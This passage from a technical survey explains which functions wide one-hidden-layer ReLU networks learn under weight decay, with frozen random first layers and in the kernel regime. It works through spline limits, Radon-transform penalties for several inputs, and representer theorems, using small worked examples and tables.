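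This also explains why N + 1 neurons are enough for N data points. A function with K kinks needs at most K + 1 neurons to reach its minimum cost. It needs one neuron per kink, facing left or right, and sometimes a second neuron at one kink to get the overall slope right. The tent has one kink and needs both neurons there. If the only kinks are at the N data inputs, the total is at most N + 1. If the network has a linear term, the function need not bend at the outermost points, and N − 2 neurons are enough to join two or more points. Parhi and Nowak conclude that any network with a linear term and at least N neurons solves the function problem exactly, if training reaches a global minimum. More neurons cannot lower that minimum, but they enlarge the set of functions that attain it.

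### Equal cost, different functions

Savarese and colleagues tested the theory on a set of 10 points. They trained one network with 20 hidden neurons and another with 100, using squared error and a weight penalty scaled by λ = 10⁻⁵, small enough for an essentially perfect fit. The smallest possible unscaled penalty for fitting these points exactly is 4.35. Both networks reached it, and so does the function that joins the points by straight lines. But the two networks learned different functions. In one stretch of the graph the slope changed gradually instead of abruptly, which leaves its total variation unchanged. The experiment clearly shows that the minimum need not be unique, but with one small dataset it shows only that training can find a global minimum in an easy case.

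Four points are enough to see how such a tie arises. Let the data be (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slopes between neighbouring points are 0, 1 and 2, so every function through them costs at least 2. Joining them by straight lines takes two neurons,

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2),

each with cost 1. But a single neuron, 2·max(0, x − 1.5), also passes through all four points. It is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and it gives 1 at x = 2 and 3 at x = 3. Its cost is 2 as well.

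There are infinitely many others, and we can describe them all. A function through these points with penalty 2 has slope 0 somewhere between the first two points and slope 2 somewhere between the last two, or its slope jumps across these values. The penalty allows a total change in slope of at most 2, so the slope can only increase from 0 to 2 and never leaves that range. Its average slope between x = 0 and x = 1 is 0, so it must be flat there and everywhere to the left. For the same reason, it must have slope 2 everywhere to the right of x = 2. All the bending therefore happens between x = 1 and x = 2, and the height at x = 2 requires the average position of the bending to be 1.5. Any way of spreading a total upward bend of 2 over this interval with that average position gives a function with penalty 2.

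One choice is to spread the bend evenly, which gives the parabola (x − 1)² between 1 and 2, with straight lines on either side and no corners. A finite network can approximate this curve without increasing the penalty. For example, ten neurons with kinks at 1.05, 1.15, …, 1.95 and output weights of 0.2 fit the four points exactly, also with a penalty of 2. A wide network can therefore look smooth even though the penalty does not favour smooth curves over corners.

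| Function through the four points | Value at x = 1.5 | Representation cost | Squared curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, kink at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | infinite |
| Two neurons, kinks at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | infinite |
| Parabola between 1 and 2, straight outside | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The functions tied under weight decay on both layers include smooth ones, but not the natural cubic spline, which has the lowest squared curvature of all interpolants. The spline's slope starts at −0.2 and ends at 2.2, so it bends slightly more in total than necessary.

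For networks with a linear term, Hanin proved a general rule for where the functions with the lowest penalty can differ. The rule depends on how the slope changes at each interior data point, from the line joining it to its left neighbour to the line joining it to its right neighbour. If the slope increases at two neighbouring points, or decreases at both, the lowest-penalty functions can differ between them. If it increases at one and decreases at the other, every lowest-penalty function is straight between them. In the four-point example, the slope increases at both x = 1 and x = 2, so the functions can differ between those two points and nowhere else. If the last point moves from (3, 3) to (3, 1), the slopes become 0, 1 and 0. The lowest penalty is still 2, but the slope now increases at x = 1 and decreases at x = 2, so only the function that joins the points with straight lines achieves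 it.

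## 2019 to 2023: the penalty when the first layer is random and frozen

When both layers train, weight decay penalises a sharp corner as much as a gradual bend of the same total size. This changes when the first layer is frozen, because the kinks stay at their random positions and only the output weights vⱼ train. Training such a network, called a random feature model, reduces to linear regression. Weight decay then penalises only ½Σvⱼ², and the curve it selects is close to a smoothing spline.

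### Sharing a bend among neighbours

Suppose the slope has to change by 2 near some point, and the neurons with kinks there have input weights of size 1. A single neuron would need an output weight of 2, whose square is 4. Ten neurons with neighbouring kinks can share the change, each with an output weight of 0.2, and their squares add up to 0.4. If both layers are trained, the balanced penalty is 2 whether one neuron makes the change or ten share it.

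When the kinks are frozen, the number of neurons that can contribute to a bend is roughly proportional to the bend's length. Spreading a slope change of size s over a length ℓ therefore incurs a penalty proportional to s²/ℓ, which is the squared curvature (s/ℓ)² multiplied by the length ℓ. As ℓ shrinks and the bend approaches a corner, the penalty grows until only one or two neurons contribute.

### The penalty for many neurons

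The same reasoning gives the exact form of the penalty. Let ρ(x) be the probability density of the kink positions, so that a short stretch of length h around x contains about kρ(x)h of the k kinks. Let m(x) be the average of w² over neurons whose kinks lie near x. The slope changes by vⱼ|wⱼ| at each kink, so over the stretch

f″(x)·h ≈ Σ vⱼ|wⱼ|.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this sum is at most Σvⱼ² · Σwⱼ², and Σwⱼ² is about kρ(x)m(x)h. Hence

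Σ vⱼ² ≥ h·f″(x)² / (k·ρ(x)m(x)),

approximately, with equality when the output weights are proportional to |wⱼ|. Adding up the stretches, the smallest penalty that produces the curvature of f is about

(1/2k) ∫ f″(x)² / (ρ(x)m(x)) dx.

This is a squared-curvature penalty weighted by location. Bending is cheap where there are many kinks and where the neurons have large input weights.

The calculation fixes the bends of f but not its overall slope and height. Heiss and colleagues use a network with neither a linear term nor an output bias, so the neurons have to supply these as well. They therefore write f = f₊ + f₋, where f₊ comes from the right-facing neurons and f₋ from the left-facing ones. Far to the left, no right-facing neuron is active, so f₊ and its slope must vanish there. Far to the right, f₋ and its slope must vanish. If the random weights and biases are symmetric about zero, half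 of the neurons near each point face each way, and each half has the weight

g(x) = ½ρ(x)m(x).

The smallest penalty is then about

(1/2k) · min [ ∫ f₊″(x)²/g(x) dx + ∫ f₋″(x)²/g(x) dx ],

where the minimum is over all ways of splitting f that satisfy these boundary conditions.

We can work out this minimum with the method used for two trained layers. Let d = f₊″ − f₋″. The sum of the two squares is ½(f″² + d²), so any difference between the two halves adds to the penalty. With both layers trained, a difference smaller than |f″| added nothing. The boundary conditions fix ∫d(t) dt and ∫t·d(t) dt, and the cheapest d that meets both turns the penalty into

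(1/2k) · [ ∫ f″(x)²/(ρ(x)m(x)) dx + A²/E[w²] + B²/E[b²] ].

Here Ax + B is the sum of the two straight lines that f follows at the far left and the far right, and E[w²] and E[b²] are the mean squares of the frozen input weights and biases.

The constant function f(x) = 1 has no curvature, but both of its outer lines have height 1 at x = 0, so B = 2 and the last term is 4/E[b²]. If all the targets are 1, the network can reduce its penalty by curving upwards outside the data, which lowers the height of both outer lines at x = 0. Heiss and colleagues note that this U-shape results from the boundary conditions. Adding an unpenalised linear term and an unpenalised output bias removes the last two terms and leaves only the weighted curvature.

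### The convergence theorem

A limiting formula for the penalty does not by itself show that the trained network approaches the function with the smallest penalty. The main theorem of Heiss and colleagues proves this. They take the network that minimises the loss plus Λ·½Σvⱼ² and let its width k grow, with the penalty strength set to

Λ = 4g(0)·k·λ.

(They penalise the full sum of squares, so their own factor is 2g(0)·k.) The network then converges to what they call an adapted regression spline, the function that minimises

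loss + λ·2g(0)·min [ ∫ f₊″²/g dx + ∫ f₋″²/g dx ].

On any bounded interval, the largest differences in height and slope between the finite network and its limit both tend to zero in probability. The second derivatives cannot converge in the same way, because the second derivative of a finite network is zero except for spikes at the kinks. The factor 2g(0) only sets the scale. If g is constant and the boundary terms are negligible, the penalty is λ∫(f″)² dx and the limit is the ordinary smoothing spline.

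The penalty strength has to grow with the width because spreading a function over more neurons lowers its penalty. At a fixed Λ, the penalty for a given smooth curve falls as 1/k, so a very wide network would hardly be regularised. The strength does not need to grow with the width when both layers are trained.

The theorem covers a wide range of losses, including some that are not convex or that depend on the slope of f. Its conditions on the random first layer are more restrictive. All kinks must lie in a bounded region, and their density there must stay above some positive value. Independent Gaussian or uniform weights and biases, the usual choices, violate the first condition because the kink position −b/w can be arbitrarily large when w is close to zero. Heiss and colleagues believe the condition can be weakened considerably but do not prove it.

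When w and b are both uniform between −a and a, the weight g equals a²/16 between −1 and 1 and falls as 1/x⁴ outside this interval. The penalty on a bend at x = 3 is therefore 81 times the penalty on the same bend near zero. This is a reason for the common advice to rescale inputs to this interval. The adapted spline should be close to the ordinary one inside the interval, but Heiss and colleagues expect that data outside it can give rather poor fits.

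### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

Training without any penalty can lead to the same curves. By the minimum-norm argument given earlier, gradient descent on output weights that start at zero reaches the limit of the ridge solutions as the penalty goes to zero. Heiss and colleagues combine this with their convergence theorem to show that, after long training, a wide network with a frozen first layer is close to the adapted version of the natural cubic spline through the data.

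Stopping earlier gives a smoother curve that misses the points slightly. To say which one, they need to match a training time t to a penalty strength Λ. They refine the rough rule Λ = 1/t by returning to the two fractions behind it, 1 − e^(−st) for gradient descent and s/(s + Λ) for the ridge penalty, where s again measures how strongly the data constrain a direction. Heiss and colleagues match these fractions in the direction that is changing fastest at the moment of stopping. The rate of change, s·e^(−st), is largest at s = 1/t, where gradient descent has covered 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the way. Setting the ridge fraction equal to this gives

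Λ = 1/((e − 1)t) ≈ 0.58/t.

For the single weight that stopped at 0.8, where the exact match is 0.25, the new rule gives 0.36 and the old one gave 0.62. Over all directions, the largest difference between the two fractions falls from 0.20 to about 0.11. But the match is worse in the slowest directions, where the ridge solution now moves up to 72 per cent further than gradient descent. Heiss and colleagues prove that the two solutions agree as the training time tends to infinity, but give no error bound for a finite time.

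One experiment tested the full chain of approximations on 16 noisy points from the curve sin(πx), evenly spaced between −1 and 1. The network had 4,096 neurons, with input weights and biases drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05. It trained for 32,768 steps of size 1/2,048, a total time of 16. For that time, the rule gives Λ ≈ 0.036. Since g(0) is 0.05²/16, the scaling formula converts Λ to λ ≈ 0.014 for the smoothing spline. The early-stopped network, the network with the ridge penalty and the smoothing spline almost coincided between −1 and 1. Far outside the data they separated, with the early-stopped network between the other two. This is a single small example, but the theory determined both penalties, leaving no parameter free to improve the match.

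### A similar theorem with the wrong weight

At about the same time, Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019) reached a similar result in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*. They proved that, with the first layer frozen, the smallest output weights that fit the data produce the function that minimises ∫f″(x)²/ν(x) dx among those that fit the data. For suitable uniform distributions of the biases, this function is a cubic spline. In their experiment on 10 points from a square wave, the network came closer to a cubic spline as they added neurons.

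Heiss and colleagues raise several objections to the theorem. The first is that the weight ν includes only the density of the kinks and omits the mean squared input weight. Jin and Montúfar, discussed below, also note this error and trace it to a typo in the computation. The missing factor makes no difference when it is constant, but it matters for common distributions, as the penalty for bending at x = 2 shows.

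| Frozen input weights and biases | Cost of a bend at x = 2 relative to x = 0, from kink density alone | With the correct weight |
|---|---|---|
| w uniform on (−1, 1), b uniform on (−2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Both uniform on (−1, 1) | 4 | 16 |
| Both Gaussian with variance 1 | 5 | 25 |

The second objection is that the proof finds the limit of the penalty but not the limit of the minimisers, which may not approach the minimiser of the limiting penalty. For example, suppose the function θ² has a dip of depth 2 at θ = 1 + 1/n, with a width much smaller than 1/n. As n grows, the value at every fixed θ becomes θ², which is smallest at 0, yet the minimisers approach 1. Heiss and colleagues rule this out for the networks by proving directly that the minimisers converge.

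They also object that the proof loses the boundary conditions. With all targets equal to 1, the theorem of Williams and colleagues predicts a horizontal line, but the network with the ridge penalty produces the U-shape. The theorem also allows any behaviour where there are no kinks, although a network must be straight there. None of these objections affects the main conclusion that a frozen first layer leads to a penalty on squared curvature, and the cubic spline is still a good description for data well inside a region of constant weight.

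Williams and colleagues also studied what happens when both layers train without a penalty. Increasing w and b of one neuron by a small percentage has the same effect on the output as increasing v by that percentage. From this it follows that, when gradient descent takes very small steps, the quantity

δ = v² − w² − b²

stays constant for each neuron throughout training. If δ is very negative, the first layer starts much larger than the output weight. The neuron's kink then hardly moves, and training mainly changes its output weight, as if the first layer were frozen. If δ is very positive, the kinks move and gather at data points. When Williams and colleagues fitted points from a sine wave with different values of δ, the learned function changed from a smooth curve to one with clusters of kinks at the data points.

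*Shallow Univariate ReLu Networks as Splines* (2020) describes the same transition in terms of a factor α that multiplies the initial first-layer weights and biases. In the limit of large α, the kinks stay in place and the result is a natural cubic smoothing spline. At intermediate α, kinks concentrated near the data points, and the fit was close to straight lines between them. So whether training both layers produces corners also depends on the relative size of the layers at the start.

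### When all weights train but the kinks hardly move

In very wide networks, a common way of choosing the initial weights has almost the same effect as freezing the first layer. Suppose the input weights and biases start with a typical size of 1, and the k output weights with a typical size of 1/√k. Changing one output weight changes the network's output at a rate of order 1. Changing one input weight changes it at a rate of only order 1/√k, because the small output weight multiplies the effect. Gradient descent therefore needs to move each output weight by only order 1/k to change a prediction by order 1. In the same time, it moves each input weight by order 1/k^(3/2), and all the input weights together change the prediction by only order 1/k.

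Researchers call this the kernel regime. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which one obtains by multiplying the derivative of the output at x with respect to each weight by the same derivative at x′, and adding up the products. A small step of gradient descent changes the prediction at x in proportion to

−Σ K(x, xᵢ)·(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

K generally changes as the weights change. If K stays close to its starting value, the network trains like a linear model with fixed features, and the minimum-norm argument applies to how far the weights move from their starting values.

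Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, turned this into a statement about functions. They first prove that training all weights and training only the output weights give similar functions, and then take the limit of infinite width. Let f₀ be the function that the network computes before training. With high probability, the trained network is within order 1/√k of the function that passes through the data and minimises

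∫ (f″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx, with ζ(x) = ρ(x)m(x).

The bound applies between the outermost data points, after the data are adjusted by a particular straight line, discussed below. Unlike Heiss and colleagues' theorem, it gives a rate. Halving the error takes about four times as many neurons.

The penalty applies to the change f − f₀ because gradient descent finds the weights closest to the starting weights among those that fit the data. In effect, training computes the initial errors yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ), passes a smooth spline through them, and adds this spline to f₀. Any irregularity in f₀ between the data points therefore remains. If f₀ were the tent through the three example points, all errors would be zero and training would leave the corner in place. Starting with pairs of identical neurons whose output weights differ only in sign avoids this by making f₀ zero everywhere.

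This also explains why a network with two trained layers can produce a cubic spline here and straight pieces under weight decay. Weight decay favours weights close to zero, whereas gradient descent in the kernel regime favours those close to their starting values, most of which are far from zero. Jin and Montúfar note that starting the weights close to zero does not remove the difference, because the linear approximation may then fail and the features may change during training.

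The spline result also depends on how the network is parameterized. Many papers on the neural tangent kernel keep the factor 1/√k outside the trainable weights. This can leave the starting function the same, but both layers then contribute comparably to learning, so Jin and Montúfar's reduction to the output weights fails. Williams and colleagues derived a corresponding penalty that allows a function to be split into parts and penalizes the squared slope of some parts instead of their squared curvature. Those parts can have corners, since the squared slope is finite at a corner.

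### Choosing the curve through the initial weights

The weight ζ is twice the g of Heiss and colleagues, and Jin and Montúfar calculate it for common starting distributions. If w and b are independent and Gaussian with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b, then

ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²).

This peaks at zero, and the peak narrows as the biases become smaller relative to the input weights. If both are uniform, with b's interval I times as wide as w's, ζ is constant between −I and I. If f₀ is also zero and the data lie in that range, the network approximates the natural cubic spline.

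One can also choose the distribution of kinks to produce a desired penalty. For any positive function r(x) with a finite integral of 1/r, drawing the kinks with density proportional to 1/r, independently of the input weights, makes the curvature penalty at x proportional to r(x). Jin and Montúfar suggest, as an idea for future experiments, placing more kinks where one expects the target to bend sharply.

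The paper's experiments support the main result in small cases. They fitted five points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with heights alternating between 1.5 and 0.5. With w drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and b between −2 and 2, the largest difference from the predicted spline fell roughly as 1/√k. Gaussian starting weights gave similar agreement. With smaller biases, the solution bent more strongly around zero. The difference between training all layers and training only the output layer fell roughly as 1/k^(3/2), faster than the 1/k that the theorem guarantees.

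Another experiment shows why the theorem has to adjust the data. Adding the line 10x + 10 to the five points does not change the spline's curvature, so the formula predicts the original spline plus that line. But the error stopped falling once the network had more than 1,280 neurons. The boundary terms derived above account for this. With these starting distributions, E[w²] = 1/3 and E[b²] = 4/3. The line has A = B = 20, so it adds 1,200 + 300 = 1,500 to the bracketed penalty, while the curvature of the natural spline through the original five points adds only about 440. The network can therefore lower its total penalty by bending a little more to reduce the penalty on the straight-line part. Jin and Montúfar found that without the added line, the formula worked well even on unadjusted data.

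Jin and Montúfar also describe the path of training. At each step, the network is close to a smoothing spline, again measured relative to f₀, whose penalty is inversely proportional to the number of steps taken. The fit is therefore strongly smoothed at first and can bend more as training continues. Heiss and colleagues use the same relation for early stopping, and this result extends it to networks in which all weights train. In the journal version, Jin and Montúfar (2023) prove the same result on implicit bias for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from part of the data.

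### From one input to several

With several inputs, a neuron's kink is a line, plane or hyperplane, and its input weight vector sets the direction in which the neuron's output rises. Jin and Montúfar give an explicit solution when the directions are uniformly distributed, the input weight vectors have length 1, and the biases are uniform over a range large enough to cover the data. Apart from f₀ and the straight-line adjustment, the wide trained network approaches a sum

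Σ cⱼ|x − xⱼ|³ + a linear function,

where |x − xⱼ| is the distance to the jth data point. The coefficients satisfy Σcⱼ = 0 and Σcⱼxⱼ = 0. With one input, this is the natural cubic spline. For the three points of the tent example, it is

f(x) = 3/2 − ¼|x|³ + ½|x − 1|³ − ¼|x − 2|³.

For more general random first layers, Heiss and colleagues published a second part of their work in 2023. They compare the network to a generalised additive model, a standard statistical method that adds up a smooth function of each input. A wide random network does the same for every direction s in the input space, not just for the input axes:

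f(x) = ∫ φ_s(s·x) ds.

Each φ_s is a function of one number, the position of x along the direction s. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty is

min ∫∫ φ_s″(r)²/g_s(r) dr ds,

where the minimum is over all families of functions φ_s that add up to f. The weight g_s(r) is the density of neurons facing in direction s, times the density of their kinks at position r, times their mean squared input weight. Each φ_s and its slope must also vanish as r goes to −∞, where no neuron facing in direction s is active. With one input, there are only two directions, right and left, each with probability ½. The formula then reduces to the split into f₊ and f₋, and the factor ½ in g comes from the two probabilities.

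Heiss and colleagues prove that the network with a ridge penalty on its output weights converges to the minimiser of this problem, again in height and slope. The results on gradient descent and early stopping also carry over. The penalty is harder to work out from a given function than with one input, because many families φ_s add up to the same f and the penalty is the minimum over all of them. Because of the square, the network can now lower the penalty by spreading a bend over neighbouring directions as well as neighbouring positions.

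## 2019 to 2026: functions of several inputs

With two inputs, the graph of a network is a surface over a plane. A single neuron v·max(0, w·x + b) is flat on one side of a straight line and slopes on the other, with a kink along that line. With d inputs, the kink is a hyperplane, a flat set of dimension d − 1. When both layers train, weight decay still penalises each neuron by |v||w| after balancing, but integrating |f″| no longer gives the sum of these penalties.

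Replacing f″ with the Laplacian Δf, the sum of the second derivatives along the d axes, makes the penalty infinite even for one neuron. The slope changes by |v||w| at every point of the kink, so with two inputs ∫|Δf| is |v||w| times the kink's infinite length. The right penalty has to count each kink once, however long it is, and separate kinks that cross. On a line, only neurons with their kink at x can bend the function at x, whereas in a plane, kinks in every direction can pass through the same point.

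### The Radon transform

The Radon transform handles both problems. It replaces a function f by its integrals over all hyperplanes. In the plane, a direction w = (cos θ, sin θ) and a number t define the line w·x = t, which is perpendicular to w and at distance |t| from the origin. The Radon transform, written Rad f(w, t) here, is the integral of f along this line. Its values can be plotted at positions (θ, t) in a second diagram.

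If f is 1 inside the unit circle and 0 outside, the recorded value is the length of the chord, 2√(1 − t²), in every direction. If f is a sharp spike at the point (1, 0), the recorded value is nonzero only for lines through that point. Those lines have t = cos θ, so a point in the plane becomes a wave-shaped curve in the diagram. A line in the plane corresponds to two points in the diagram, because (w, t) and (−w, −t) describe the same line. In medical computed tomography, each X-ray measures the total density along its path, and a computer inverts the transform to obtain an image.

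### From the surface back to the neurons

Ongie and colleagues used this transform to extend the one-input theorem. Take a network with an unpenalised linear term and input weights of length 1, and let α(w, t) be the density of output weight on the neurons max(0, w·x − t). The kink of such a neuron passes through x exactly when t = w·x. Taking the Laplacian of the network therefore gives

Δf(x) = ∫ α(w, w·x) dw,

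where w runs over all directions. The right-hand side adds up the output weights of all neurons whose kinks pass through x. With one input there are only two directions, and this is the earlier equation f″ = p + q.

To find the penalty, we have to recover α from these sums. A standard result on the Radon transform lets us do this by applying the operator (−Δ)^((d−1)/2), taking the Radon transform, and multiplying by γ_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). The operator −Δ multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency ω by |ω|², so (−Δ)^(s/2) multiplies it by |ω|^s, whether or not s is even.

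The inverse recovers α only if α gives (w, t) and (−w, −t) equal weight. We can always arrange this, because two neurons that share a kink and face opposite ways differ only by a straight-line function, which the unpenalised term can supply. Sharing the weight equally between them never increases the total, and Ongie and colleagues prove that it leaves only one possible α. The cost is the total mass of this α:

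R(f) = γ_d ∫∫ |Rad[(−Δ)^((d+1)/2) f](w, t)| dw dt.

Of the d + 1 derivatives in this formula, two turn each neuron into a spike along its kink. The other d − 1 make up for the smoothing that comes from integrating over hyperplanes of dimension d − 1. When d is odd and f is smooth and decays fast enough, we can also integrate first and differentiate afterwards:

R(f) = γ_d ∫∫ |∂^(d+1)/∂t^(d+1) Rad f(w, t)| dw dt.

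When d = 1, a hyperplane is a single point, so the Radon transform of a function is its value at that point. The operator is then −f″. Each of the two directions contributes ∫|f″|, and multiplying their sum by γ₁ = ½ gives ∫|f″|, as expected.

A single neuron needs more care because it grows without limit and its integrals over hyperplanes diverge. Ongie and colleagues therefore define the cost indirectly, using the fact that the integral of |g| is the largest value ∫gψ can take when the test function ψ stays between −1 and 1. Integration by parts moves the derivatives and the Radon transform from f to ψ, which can be as smooth as needed. For the neuron v·max(0, w·x − t) with |w| = 1, the integral reduces to v·ψ(w, t), whose largest value is |v|. For an input weight of any length, the cost is |v||w|. For several neurons with different kinks, the cost is the sum of these terms. Ongie and colleagues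 prove that this definition gives the representation cost of every function, including those whose cost is infinite.

Without the unpenalised linear term, no equally simple formula is available. Let a be the average gradient of f over a very large sphere. The cost is at least the larger of R(f) and 2|a|, and at most their sum. With one input, 2a is f′(−∞) + f′(+∞), and the cost equals the lower bound, which is the formula of Savarese and colleagues. With two inputs, the function |x₁| + x₂ reaches the upper bound, where R(f) and 2|a| are both 2 and the cost is 4. The neurons that produce the fold |x₁| can tilt the surface only along x₁, so other neurons must supply the slope along x₂. With one input, by contrast, |x| + x is the single neuron 2·max(0, x), which costs 2.

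### A sum of curves over all directions

The same penalty has a reading that needs no Radon transform. As with a frozen first layer, f is a sum of curves φ_s(s·x), one for each direction s, apart from a straight-line function. The neurons facing in direction s have a density of output weight φ_s″(t) at t, so the cost is

R(f) = ∫∫ |φ_s″(t)| dt ds.

The penalty on a surface f is the total variation of the slope of its curves φ_s, added up over all directions s. The frozen-layer penalty uses a weighted square of φ_s″ instead of its absolute value. If opposite directions share a curve, f determines every φ_s up to a straight line, and the Radon formula gives φ_s″.

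A function that varies along only one direction therefore has the same penalty for any number of inputs. For example, the ridge max(0, 1 − |s·x|) has slopes 0, 1, −1 and 0 along s and is constant in all other directions. Its slope changes by 1, 2 and 1 in absolute value, so its penalty is 4 whether x has two coordinates or a thousand.

### Smooth functions and bumps

When the number of inputs d is odd, the smoothness penalty on f is finite if f and all its derivatives up to order d + 1 are absolutely integrable. The condition involves derivatives up to order 4 for three inputs and up to order 100 for 99 inputs. It is far from necessary, since a single neuron has a finite penalty but not a continuous gradient.

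Narrow spikes have a large penalty because the formula contains so many derivatives. Squeezing a function towards the origin, from f(x) to f(x/ε), multiplies its penalty by 1/ε, whatever the dimension d. If the formula had only d derivatives, squeezing would leave the penalty unchanged, as it does for ∫|f′| on a line. If it had fewer than d, squeezing would lower the penalty, so any data could be fitted with an ever-smaller penalty by using ever-narrower spikes at the data points.

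Bumps confined to a ball are a natural test, because a network needs something like them to fit one unusual example among many ordinary ones. Ongie and colleagues showed that when the number of inputs d is odd and at least 3, the bump (1 − |x|²)^k, set to zero outside the unit ball, has a finite penalty if k is at least (d + 1)/2. For d = 3 and k = 2, the penalty is about 46.3.

Wojtowytsch (2022), in *Optimal Bump Functions for Shallow ReLU Networks*, found an error in their proof that this condition on k is also necessary. The condition is still necessary, because it follows from a smoothness theorem in the same paper. For odd d, a radial function (one that depends only on |x|) with finite cost has (d − 1)/2 continuous derivatives away from the origin, and its next derivative is bounded. A bump with a smaller k is not this smooth at the edge of the ball.

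Wojtowytsch also looked for the cheapest function that equals 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball. For a radial function, the curve is the same in every direction, so f(x) is the average of g(s·x) over all s, for a single curve g. The average of g over directions has the same cost as g itself if g is symmetric, which turns the search into a one-dimensional problem. With three inputs, the best curve is

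g(u) = 1 − 3|u| for |u| ≤ ½, |u| − 1 for ½ ≤ |u| ≤ 1, and 0 beyond.

The function g falls from 1 to −½ and then rises to 0. Averaging over directions in three dimensions is the same as averaging g over the interval from 0 to |x|. For |x| ≥ 1, the positive centre and the negative flanks cancel, so the bump is zero outside the ball. Inside, it is 1 − 3|x|/2 up to |x| = ½ and (1 − |x|)²/(2|x|) from there to |x| = 1, so it is never negative. The slope of g changes by −1, 4, −6, 4 and −1, and the absolute values of these changes add up to a penalty of 16, about a third of the penalty for the smoother bump.

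The cheapest bump has a pointed tip in every odd dimension, and its cost approaches 3.6d as d grows. Flattening the tip makes a drastic difference. If the function has to equal 1 on a whole ball of radius ε, then for large enough d the cost is at least

ε²√d / (1 − ε²)^((d+1)/2).

For ε = ½, this bound more than quadruples every time d increases by 10. The pointed bump has a small penalty because its curve g can start to fall immediately. With a flat top, g must stay at 1 up to distance ε, and making the flanks cancel after that takes much larger changes of slope.

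| Function of d inputs | Representation cost |
|---|---|
| Ridge max(0, 1 − \|s·x\|) | 4 for every d |
| Cheapest bump, 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball | 16 for d = 3, about 3.6d for large d |
| The same with a flat top of radius ε | grows exponentially with d |
| Cone max(0, 1 − \|x\|), d ≥ 2 | infinite |
| Pyramid max(0, 1 − \|x₁\| − … − \|x_d\|), d ≥ 2 | infinite |

### Why the pyramid is impossible

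Every function of one input made of finitely many linear pieces has a finite penalty, but most such functions of two or more inputs do not. The simplest example from Ongie and colleagues is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). For d = 2, this is an ordinary square pyramid, whose edges end at the corners of its base. A neuron's kink extends infinitely, and finitely many neurons can cancel a kink only along its full length, so no finite network with one hidden layer computes the pyramid.

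The formula shows that even an infinitely wide network cannot do this by combining kinks in slightly different directions. Along a line that cuts off a small corner of the base, at distance τ from the corner and not parallel to any edge, the pyramid rises to a height proportional to τ over a length proportional to τ. Its integral along the line is therefore a positive constant times τ². The integral is zero once the line moves past the corner, so the second derivative of the Radon transform with respect to t jumps there.

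For d = 2, the formula takes three derivatives, so one more remains. This last step multiplies each wave in t by its frequency, which turns a jump at t₀ into a term proportional to 1/(t − t₀). The integral of that term's absolute value diverges for almost every direction, so the pyramid has an infinite penalty.

The result for more inputs follows from the one for two. Setting all inputs except x₁ and x₂ to zero turns every neuron into a neuron of two inputs with an equal or shorter input weight vector, so it cannot raise the penalty. It also turns the d-dimensional pyramid into the two-dimensional one. If the d-dimensional pyramid had a finite penalty, the two-dimensional one would too, which contradicts the two-input result. A network with two hidden layers, however, computes the pyramid exactly with a few finite weights.

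The cone max(0, 1 − |x|) has an infinite weight penalty for a related reason. Its slope jumps along the sphere |x| = 1, but Wojtowytsch cites a theorem that a function represented by a single hidden layer with a finite weight penalty can have corners only along countably many flat sets, which rules out any curved fold, however slight.

Ongie and colleagues conjectured that a function made of finitely many flat pieces has a finite smoothness penalty only if some finite network computes it exactly. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proved the conjecture. For example, max(0, x₁, x₂) has only three flat pieces, but its penalty is infinite because its three folds start at the origin instead of running through it.

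With one input, joining neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives a fit with the lowest possible weight-decay penalty. With two inputs, the natural counterpart is to divide the region between the data points into triangles and place a flat piece over each. But the folds of such a surface generally end at data points, so its penalty is generally infinite and weight decay cannot select it.

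### Finitely many neurons are still enough

The penalty is more complicated for functions of several inputs, but the regularised problem still has a simple solution. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*, proved that among all functions with finite R, some minimiser of the loss plus λR is a finite network with a linear term. This is a representer theorem, which guarantees that a minimisation over an infinite-dimensional space of functions has a solution built from finitely many pieces, in this case neurons.

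Ongie and Parhi derive the 2026 version of this theorem from a framework that covers any method with adjustable parameters and a penalty on them. The framework defines each method's representation cost in the same way as for networks, first for the functions the method can compute exactly and then for their limits. This gives the usual kernel norm for kernel methods and the Radon formula for networks with one hidden layer.

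For ReLU networks, adding the limit functions does not allow a fit to the data with a smaller penalty than finite networks can reach or approach. Suppose finite networks f₁, f₂, … converge to f and their penalties converge to R(f). At the N data points, the errors fₙ − f shrink to zero. For each data point, choose a finite network that equals 1 there and 0 at all the others. Adding small multiples of these N networks to fₙ corrects the errors exactly. The penalty of a sum is at most the sum of the penalties, and a small multiple of a network has a proportionally small penalty, so the penalty added by the corrections shrinks to zero. Finite networks can therefore match f on the data with a penalty as close to R(f) as we like.

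For one hidden layer, Ongie and Parhi conclude that at most N neurons are enough for N data points. If the width is at least N, every global minimum of the loss plus weight decay computes a function that also minimises the loss plus λR over all functions of finite cost. This needs three conditions:

- The network has an unpenalised linear term and an unpenalised output bias.
- No two different straight-line functions agree at all the data points. This holds with probability one for d + 1 or more points drawn from a probability density.
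- The loss grows without limit as the predictions do. Squared error meets this condition. The logistic loss, common in classification, does not, because it keeps falling as correct predictions grow.

The elimination argument used earlier for Bach's convex problem also applies here, but gives a slightly smaller number of neurons. Straight-line functions account for d + 1 of the N dimensions in which predictions on the data can vary, and the unpenalised terms cover these. Any network with more than N − d − 1 neurons can therefore lose one without changing its predictions or increasing its penalty. With one input, this is the N − 2 found before.

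### One idea under several names

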